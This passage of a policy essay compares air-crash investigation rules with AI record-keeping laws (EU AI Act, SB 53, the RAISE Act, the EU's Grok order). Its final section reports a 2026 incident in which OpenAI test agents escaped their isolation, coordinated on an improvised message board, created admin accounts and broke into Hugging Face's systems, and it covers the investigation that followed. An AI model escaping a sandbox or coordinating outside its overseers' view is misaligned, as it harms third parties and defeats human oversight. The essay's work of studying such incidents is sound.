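Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Compensatory damages were about $42.3 million, so that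 limit would reduce the total to roughly $169 million.

Most of what the public knows about the Key Largo data came out because the case reached a jury, which few such cases do. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine in California, killing the driver. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential.

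### How investigators take custody after an air crash

The plaintiffs in Benavides compared one of the car's computers to the "black box" that investigators use to find the cause of a plane crash. An airliner carries two such recorders, in cases built to survive impact and fire. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech and other sounds. Regulations specify what the data recorder must capture, so investigators know beforehand what it should contain.

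The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil air accidents in the United States. Until it arrives, the aircraft's operator, usually an airline, has to protect the evidence. The operator's duties appear in eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*:

- It must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all records about the aircraft's operation, maintenance and crew until the NTSB takes custody or releases them.
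- Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage. Anyone who has to move it should first record its original position if possible.
- The operator must keep all its internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the NTSB says otherwise.

These duties are much stricter than the ordinary American duty to preserve evidence. An airline has to keep its records after a serious accident or incident even if nobody is likely to sue and, unlike with a legal hold, its lawyers cannot decide when the duty ends.

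The rule still relies on the airline to behave honestly until investigators take over. It also addresses only the operator, so it does not expressly cover the manufacturer's design files. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers is in some ways both manufacturer and operator, while a company that uses the model to run an agent is more like an airline. A similar rule for AI would need to cover both companies.

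The NTSB also investigates some car crashes, but car recorders are less reliable than aircraft recorders. After a fatal Tesla crash in Texas, investigators found that fire had destroyed the car's onboard storage device. They took a damaged module from the restraint system, which can record speed and seat belt use, to the agency's recorder laboratory.

### The manufacturer as a technical party

Investigators need the manufacturer's engineers to explain how its system works, so the NTSB lets companies with relevant expertise join an investigation as "parties". Parties take part directly only in gathering facts. The agency's staff do their own analysis, though a party can submit proposed findings. The NTSB form that sets out these terms excludes lawyers and anyone representing claimants or insurers.

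The rules on FindLaw allow the agency to share one party's confidential information with the others, but it must protect that information as far as possible. An older version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also let parties tell their own organisations what they needed to know to prevent another accident, but any wider release needed the lead investigator's approval. This seems a sensible compromise, since a company can repair a dangerous fault without publishing its own theory of who was to blame.

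Tesla broke these terms in 2018, when it was a party to the investigation of a crash in Mountain View, California, that killed a driver using Autopilot. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt revoked that status in a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, because Tesla had issued an incomplete press statement that speculated about the cause (NTSB, 2018). According to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*, Tesla said it had withdrawn because the agreement stopped it from releasing information about Autopilot, and it thought withholding that information was bad for public safety.

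Tesla was right that silence can do harm, because investigations can be slow and other drivers may need a warning. But it had used its public statements to blame the dead driver. If a company holds the data and can choose what to publish while the investigators stay silent, most people will hear only its side.

Under the party system, the investigator controls publication, whereas a redaction right gives an AI developer much of that control.

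Independent investigators can also clear a company. In a more recent Texas case, a Tesla driver hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. That finding helps Tesla more than its own press release would, because the NTSB is independent.

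### Cockpit recordings and investigators' reports in court

US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings to the public, and pilots would have good reason to object if their last words were broadcast. The NTSB does publish a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. In a lawsuit, a judge can examine the rest privately and give it to the parties if they could not otherwise get a fair trial, but must restrict what they do with it.

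A different restriction covers the NTSB's conclusions. Investigators write factual reports, which courts can admit as evidence. The Board, which heads the agency, then adopts a separate report with findings and a probable cause. A federal statute bars the use of any part of the Board's report in a damages suit over a matter the report mentions.

The Benavides plaintiffs wanted to use at trial the NTSB's report on an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, arguing that the statute excluded a report only from lawsuits about the same accident. Bloom rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), reasoning that the "matter" in the statute could be a suspected design defect that both crashes shared. She also excluded the NTSB's safety recommendations but let the plaintiffs use investigators' factual reports.

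Courts usually justify the restriction by saying that Congress wanted the NTSB to be able to speak freely. If its reports could decide lawsuits worth hundreds of millions of dollars, companies and claimants would have a strong incentive to influence the wording. But the restriction also means that jurors may have to decide a technical question without hearing what the government's experts concluded. The NTSB had already urged Tesla to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, which was close to what the plaintiffs were trying to prove.

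The plaintiffs won anyway, but they had the snapshot and could pay experts to interpret it. The restriction would be much harder to defend if claimants could not get the underlying data either.

### Which of these rules would suit AI developers

The easiest rule to copy is probably the duty to freeze records after a serious incident until an outside investigator releases them. Investigators would rarely need to seize anything, because a developer can copy its logs and keep its service running. But the Key Largo case shows that preserving a file is not enough if nobody can find it. Investigators should also be able to search the developer's systems, or at least check how the developer searched them.

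In Benavides, the Florida Highway Patrol had custody of the crucial evidence, the Autopilot computer, for five years, but it did not know how to read it and asked Tesla for help. The NTSB, by contrast, has its own laboratory. An agency investigating AI incidents would need people who can read agent transcripts and query large databases, or it would depend on the developer it was investigating.

The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account only because a second copy of the data had survived in the car. A chatbot or agent normally runs on a company's servers, so an incident usually leaves no physical evidence, and there may be no other copy of the data unless the customer keeps its own logs. Car owners may be losing this safeguard too. Greentheonly says Tesla has tightened its controls so much that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

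Flight recorders are also much easier to standardise than records of AI agents. Every aircraft has an altitude and an airspeed, but agents may write code, negotiate contracts or answer medical questions, with different tools for each. Regulators could still require a few common items, such as the exact model version, the agent's instructions, its tool calls and any human approvals. The full transcript would have to stay in whatever form the developer uses.

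The amount of data an investigator needs depends on the question. Finding out why one agent emptied a customer's account may require only that agent's transcripts and a few related records. Finding out how often the same fault occurs might require millions of other people's conversations, which raises the privacy problems that came up over the ChatGPT logs. A cockpit recording, by contrast, mostly captures a few people at work who know that the recorder is running.

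The treatment of cockpit recordings is still a good example to follow for sensitive transcripts. Investigators could read the whole record and publish only the relevant parts, and a judge could order further disclosure if a lawsuit required it. Trade secrets are harder to protect if several companies join the investigation, because a developer might have to show its hidden instructions or safety filters to a cloud provider that sells a competing model. Investigators could keep such material from the other parties, but those parties would then have less chance to spot a mistake.

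It is much less clear that AI investigators' conclusions should stay out of court. Excluding them might make developers more candid, but people harmed by an AI system may have no other expert who has seen the evidence. If legislators copy the restriction, they should at least guarantee claimants access to the transcripts and factual reports.

The trigger for freezing records is the hardest part to copy. An air crash is obvious, and the name of the recovered Tesla file shows that the car made the snapshot because its airbags had gone off. When an AI agent quietly sends confidential files to the wrong people, nothing triggers a freeze. If nobody notices for months, a developer on a 30-day deletion schedule will have deleted the transcripts showing how the problem began. A developer could freeze records automatically when an agent deletes a database or moves money without approval, but for quieter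 failures investigators would still depend on how long the developer ordinarily keeps its logs.

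## Laws and official orders that fix how long records are kept

Lawmakers can set how long records must be kept. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the records that AI companies must keep. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered the social media platform X to preserve its records about the chatbot Grok. The laws protect safety documents much better than transcripts of what a model did.

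| Rule | Who must keep what | For how long | Who may demand it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs (from December 2027) | Suppliers and business users of high-risk systems: automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, documentation (from December 2027) | Suppliers of high-risk systems: technical and quality-control documents | 10 years | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
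| EU code of practice (2025) | Signatories that develop general-purpose models: model documentation and, for the most capable models, descriptions of safety tests and incident records | 10 years; at least 5 for incident records | The Commission's AI Office | None in the code, but breaches of the Act itself can cost €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 (from January 2026) | Frontier developers: unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years | No authority named | None listed for failing to keep them |
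| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers: unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years | No authority named | None listed for failing to keep them |
| EU order on Grok (January 2026) | X: internal documents and data about Grok | Until the end of 2026 | European Commission | 1% of worldwide annual turnover |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A chatbot is not high-risk merely because its model is powerful. But a company that builds a recruitment tool on that model and sells the tool under its own name is the tool's "provider" and must keep its records.

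EU lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *Article 18* in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act.

*Article 12* on the European Commission's AI Act site requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider must then keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that this duty covers only logs under the provider's control. If a recruitment tool runs on an employer's own computers, the provider may have no logs to keep. The employer must then keep them, because the same six-month minimum applies to organisations that use high-risk systems, as the appliedAI Institute's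 *Record keeping* explains. Banks store their logs with the documents they keep under financial services law.

For most systems, the Act does not list what a log must contain. The log must help people trace problems and monitor the system, but a list of times, error codes and file numbers might meet that requirement without showing an investigator what the model had read or written.

The ten-year rule covers more informative records. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the decisions of outside certification bodies among them. Under an annex to the Act, the technical documentation must contain test logs and signed and dated test reports. The provider of a high-risk system must therefore keep for ten years some raw evidence of how it tested the system.

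Suppose a recruitment tool goes on sale on 1 January 2028 and rejects an applicant on 3 March. The provider must keep the log of that decision until 3 September. If someone notices in October that the tool has been rejecting older applicants, the provider may already have lawfully deleted the log. It must keep its test records until 2038, however. An investigator could therefore find out whether it had tested for age bias, but perhaps not what happened to this applicant.

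The Act also requires EU countries to decide what happens to the ten-year documents if a provider goes bankrupt. Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights doesn't address this problem, because it lasts only as long as the company exists. After a serious incident, the Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. This is less strict than the rule against moving the wreckage of an aircraft.

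### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, a separate part of the AI Act has applied to general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can show they comply with it by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI (Grok's developer) signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

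Signatories fill in a standard form about each model's design, training data and computing power, and keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model's release. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", they must also keep for ten years a detailed description of their safety evaluations, the results and the safeguards they used. They keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for the documentation.

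The errors that Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-Bench Airline show that a description of an evaluation cannot replace its transcripts. The code partly addresses this by requiring a developer's safety report to the AI Office to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must supply more if the Office asks.

Five samples can show what a test looked like but are unlikely to include rare misconduct. If a model cheated in 1% of runs, five random transcripts would have about a 5% chance of including an example. The Office would need about 300 transcripts for a 95% chance. It can ask for that many, but the code does not specify how long developers must keep the full set of transcripts from which they would draw the sample.

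### California and New York

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, and the Justice Department's 2026 guidance to prosecutors sets no retention period. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

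The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these larger developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

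SB 53 does not give the state a specific right to inspect what the developer kept. California's attorney general could probably obtain it through ordinary investigative powers, but would need a reason to open an investigation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Failing to keep the unredacted text is not on that list.

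A developer that commits in its framework to keeping all evaluation transcripts for three years could be fined for breaking the framework if it deletes them after two. The law doesn't require that commitment, though, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it.

The New York State Senate's earlier version of the RAISE Act required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol, with a record of every revision, for as long as a model was deployed plus five years. Developers also had to make unredacted versions available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a further duty to keep material detailed enough for regulators and independent auditors to review.

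Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the earlier text with a five-year rule worded almost the same as California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the list of violations that can be fined again omits failure to retain documents.

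Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* observes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. This lets developers avoid duplicating paperwork, which is a decent argument for the change. But New York could have copied California's forms and still kept its own rules on test records and government access. Those rules would have helped an investigator much more than another copy of the same report.

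### Incident reports

Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident in California, and 72 hours in New York after determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

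The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither law requires the developer to attach transcripts or to stop deleting them. An incident this serious would normally trigger the ordinary duty to preserve evidence, but only for transcripts that still exist.

The definition is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, would not appear to qualify.

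One kind of critical incident does not require an injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Transcripts would usually be the main evidence, so a developer that discards them after a few days is less likely to discover incidents it must report.

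New York's new oversight office can make rules to implement the law and may consider requiring more information after an incident. It could use this power to ask for transcripts. But the law refers to "reporting or publication requirements", so a developer might challenge a rule that made it store transcripts before any incident.

### A safety policy and the transcripts behind it

Suppose a developer's framework forbids the release of a model that sabotages its assigned task in more than 1% of test runs. The developer runs 1,000 tests, its software counts six cases of sabotage, and the published summary reports that the model passed. The developer removes the 1% threshold and the number of cases from the public version for security reasons.

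Three years later an investigator obtains the unredacted document and learns that the rate was 0.6%. If the software missed another ten cases, though, the true rate was 1.6% and the developer should not have released the model. The investigator would need the transcripts to find out, but the developer could have deleted them a week after the release without breaking the five-year rule in either state.

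Both state laws penalise large developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Without transcripts, it would be very hard to prove that a statement about a test was false, so the lack of a retention rule also weakens this penalty.

Developers have fair objections to keeping every transcript for five years. Storage is expensive, and an archive of tests on biological weapons or hacking would be dangerous if someone stole it. A rule could meet most of these objections if it covered only the tests that a developer relied on when deciding to release a model, and required separate, restricted storage for the most dangerous material.

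### The order on Grok

On 8 January 2026 the European Commission announced that X must keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had found that Grok would turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. On 5 January the Commission had called the images of undressed women and children unlawful and appalling.

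The European Commission ordered X to retain internal records on the AI chatbot Grok by extending an order it had already sent the company. The earlier order was from January 2025 and covered the recommender systems that choose which posts people see, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*.

The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok when it issued the order, which The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes as preventive. Being able to act this early is a considerable advantage over litigation. The Commission acted within days and did not have to persuade a judge, whereas The New York Times had been suing OpenAI for more than 16 months before a judge ordered the company to keep deleted chats. But the Commission's order could save only the records that X still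 had.

Article 72 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the likely basis for the Commission's order to X about Grok. The article, which Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces, lets the Commission require very large platforms and search engines to keep any documents needed to check their compliance. A service counts as very large if it reaches at least 10% of the EU's population each month. The Commission can also order these services to explain their algorithms and give access to their databases, but X keeps custody of its records throughout.

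X could be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for disobeying the order, even through negligence. That is stricter than the American rule on lost electronic evidence, which reserves the harshest penalties for intentional loss. But the fine for breaking the DSA's main rules can reach 6% (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A platform that cared only about money might therefore prefer to lose the evidence and risk the smaller fine, although the Commission might find the same facts elsewhere and impose both fines.

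The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The main questions are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission the required risk report beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also widened an investigation from 2023 to cover Grok's role in recommending posts. It could impose measures on X before reaching a decision, or accept binding promises from the company, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*.

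X might claim that training logs and safety tests belonged to xAI and so fell outside an order addressed to X. The words "relating to Grok" make that claim harder to sustain, but the Commission would be wise to say explicitly whether the order covers those records. Vergnolle found that X had already left Grok unassessed in all three of its annual risk reports, although it had built Grok into the platform. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that the reports should have covered.

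On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle wrote about the investigation as still undecided. The retention order will expire on 31 December, during the investigation, unless the Commission extends it again.

On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia announced that they were suing X, the former xAI companies and their owner SpaceX over claims that Grok was safe (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). The defendants therefore have a duty to preserve evidence relevant to the two suits, even after the EU order ends. That duty might not cover everything European investigators need, and the Commission cannot enforce it.

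A retention order can preserve only what a company has recorded. Oregon's complaint alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to a national clearing house in 2025, and that over 90% of them could not initially be followed up because they lacked details of the user and location. If xAI never recorded those details, an order to keep its files would not supply them.

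The Commission may soon be able to use the same power on OpenAI. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* confirms that ChatGPT now faces the DSA's extra rules. A retention order could cover the conversation logs and internal documents needed to check whether OpenAI follows those rules. It might not cover records of OpenAI's other products or unreleased models.

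### Limits on storing personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) pushes companies to delete records, because it forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so each organisation has to justify the one it chooses. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than the AI Act's fine for deleting logs too soon, so a cautious company might well choose to delete logs early rather than risk keeping them too long.

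The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a test database in *Digi* (2022). A Hungarian internet provider had copied customers' details into the database to fix a server fault, then left the copy in place for about 18 months, until an ethical hacker got into it. The court accepted that a company may use customers' data to test for and correct errors, but held that it may not keep the test database after that work is finished. An AI developer could probably justify keeping conversations while it investigates a fault, but would struggle to justify keeping all of them forever in case one reveals a fault later.

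The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, which includes storing data when another EU law requires it. The company can refuse a request to erase data that it needs for that purpose. These rules cover the AI Act's six-month logs. They should also cover personal data in X's files on Grok, as long as X keeps only what the order requires and does not use it for anything else.

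The AI Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". This exception probably doesn't allow a company to delete a log earlier just because it contains someone's name, since the GDPR sets no shorter period of its own and allows companies to keep personal data when the law requires it. After six months, the provider needs another justification for keeping such a log, such as evidence that faults in this type of system usually take a year to surface.

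Orders from outside Europe are harder to reconcile with the GDPR, because a legal obligation to keep data must come from the EU or one of its member states, so an American judge's preservation order does not qualify by itself. A company could instead rely on its legitimate interest in obeying the court, which it must weigh against users' privacy, or on an exception to the right of erasure for data needed in legal claims. Both are less certain than an EU law would be, which helps explain why the agreement that ended the ChatGPT preservation order excluded requests from Europe.

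SB 53 and the RAISE Act barely conflict with the GDPR, because a safety framework contains little personal data. A law that required developers to keep raw conversations would seriously conflict with it. Removing names would not be enough to resolve the conflict, because the GDPR still treats data as personal if someone could work out who wrote it. Heavier redaction can ruin the evidence, as OpenAI's first sample showed.

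The GDPR can also help people preserve evidence. If a company no longer needs someone's data but that person needs it for a legal claim, they can require the company to keep the data and stop using it for most other purposes. A European harmed by a chatbot could therefore, without going to court, stop the developer from deleting their conversations. An American's preservation demand has no such force. The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, so a bereaved family would have to rely on national law or a judge.

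## The records of the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents taking the test from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

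### The records OpenAI held

OpenAI's servers held almost all the evidence of why the agents did this. The company had transcripts of the agents' runs, including their chains of thought, and the contents of a "message board" that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. It also had the models themselves and staff messages about earlier warnings. Hugging Face's own server logs could show what the agents did there, but not what they were thinking.

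OpenAI saved some of the records before anyone asked for them. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had brought down the Artifactory server, staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline and preserved its storage. On 20 July, OpenAI copied a later message board that the agents had set up on the replacement server.

At this point responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, then wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised. This is normal after an intrusion, but wiping a machine destroys any evidence on it unless someone copies the disk first. A company with hostile agents inside its network can't leave everything untouched the way an airline leaves wreckage, so a similar rule for AI incidents would have to require copying the disks before wiping them.

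The agents behind most of the attack ran on an experimental research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI had stopped using the model by 25 July, and moved its checkpoints to restricted storage. This preserved the best means of finding out why the model behaved as it did, but for the time being nobody could use the checkpoints, including OpenAI's own researchers.

The older records were at greater risk of routine deletion. Agents had left their first known message for one another on 12 May, during a training run. Under a 30-day retention schedule, the transcript would have been deleted on 11 June, more than five weeks before OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI publishes no retention period for training logs, but at least some of these records survived, since it quotes the May message in its report and says it has reviewed millions of past runs.

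### The states' preservation demand

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information". They listed eleven categories of material:

- Four concern the July intrusion: the event itself, how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model, and any internal review or public statement.
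- Four go beyond it: agents' use of exposed credentials on other services, past and present tests of advanced hacking, earlier unauthorised intrusions, and notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves.
- Three concern the company: its policies for testing models safely, any complaints or recommendations about safeguards, and the staff who were involved or knew about any of these subjects.

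None of the categories has a start date. Read literally, the request for material about any policy to make any test safe would cover much of what OpenAI's safety staff write. But the attorneys general had good reason to ask about earlier incidents. If agents had already escaped in May and staff had complained, the July intrusion would look much more foreseeable.

The letter is a preservation demand, not a court order, so OpenAI could not be in contempt of court for ignoring it. The signatories warned that failing to keep the material could lead to sanctions for spoliation if they later sued. OpenAI probably already had a duty to preserve the main records, because by 20 July it knew that its agents had broken into another company. The letter made more difference to records less closely related to the dispute, such as an engineer's complaint from the spring. It could not make irrelevant documents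 relevant, but OpenAI would struggle to show that it had deleted the complaint by accident if it did so after receiving the letter.

The attorneys general took much of their wording from Reuters and OpenAI's blog. They did not mention the message board, which turned out to be one of the two main records of the incident, but their first category was broad enough to include it. This is a decent argument for broad demands, since outsiders can name only the records they have heard of.

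In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird complained that OpenAI had been vague and had played down the breach. The coalition's letter asked the company to keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop hacking tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them responsibly. It did not ask for any documents, and the states still had no access to the evidence.

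### Subpoenas from Alabama and California

Alabama, one of the 15 states, demanded access on 20 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests, and OpenAI had until 14 September to respond. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced four days after the demand that the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws.

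The subpoena is much stricter about lost evidence than the letter is. OpenAI must tell the state immediately if it loses or destroys anything relevant. For any document that no longer exists, it must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. It must also list every document it withholds as privileged, with the author, the recipients and the reason. The New York Times' lawyers spent months trying to get comparable information about deleted ChatGPT logs.

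The subpoena could be difficult to enforce. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that it states no penalty and that none of its requests mentions Alabama consumers. OpenAI could therefore argue that a state consumer law does not cover a test in its own research systems.

The production rules also suit emails better than agent transcripts. Alabama wants each page as a separate image, with a text file for each document and no more than 1,000 images in a folder. The transcripts that outside investigators later examined often contained many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 of them would fill about two million pages and 2,000 folders. The state would need software, and people who understand agents, to make sense of them.

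One of Alabama's requests is for the name of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a safety or security concern about any model test. According to The Next Web, this complements the states' demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and the names would help Alabama find witnesses. But engineers who know that a written complaint will put their names in a government file may raise their concerns in person rather than in writing. Alabama could have asked for the complaints first and sought names only where it needed to interview someone.

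California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation, and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then the company was finding more victims. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models.

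Those organisations can also lose their own records before they learn that an agent accessed their systems. If an agent got into a company's website in May and the company keeps its server logs for 90 days, the logs from May would be gone by September. If OpenAI notified the company only then, the company would have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent did.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the attorney general accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations and endangering public and private computer systems. The stonewalling claim is only an allegation, but it suggests that California did not get what it wanted by subpoena. In the lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce records.

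Less is publicly known about federal inquiries. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three outsiders saw much of the evidence before any state did, because OpenAI invited them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, is from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

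OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the visitors back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for six days in all. The visitors took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

By the end, they had examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. About 1,200 agents had posted there, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

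The three could apparently read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They mention evidence they failed to collect before leaving and anecdotes they could not check afterwards. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask staff for each new set of data. OpenAI selected the copies they saw and kept custody of all the records.

They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

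The investigators did not cover the agents' message boards in May or their break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, because both fell outside the period they examined. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its plans to prevent another. They also did not study whether the agents might have done something worse, or how the agents had learned to behave this way in training.

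They also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model behind the other 5%. Without the research model, they could not, for example, rerun the test with the message board removed, and they had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written.

### A test for missing transcripts

The three investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them everything. On the first visit they received about 280 transcripts, which OpenAI staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This was a reasonable way to find relevant material quickly, but it could easily miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways.

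On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

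For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search for any agent in the test that had used the board. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a probable author for six more. With one message untraced, agents outside the set could still have written up to about 5% of all messages, but a large hidden group was very unlikely.

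This worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. The news organisations suing OpenAI had no second record to compare with their sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, so they could not run the same test. OpenAI supplied both records here, which weakens the test, but it would have been hard to remove an agent from the transcripts and also find every trace of it on the board.

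OpenAI deserves credit for confirming an unwelcome result and then handing over more data. It had earlier said that assembling a broader set would take substantial extra time. If the investigators had accepted the first 280 transcripts, they would have published an account based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

### What OpenAI could remove

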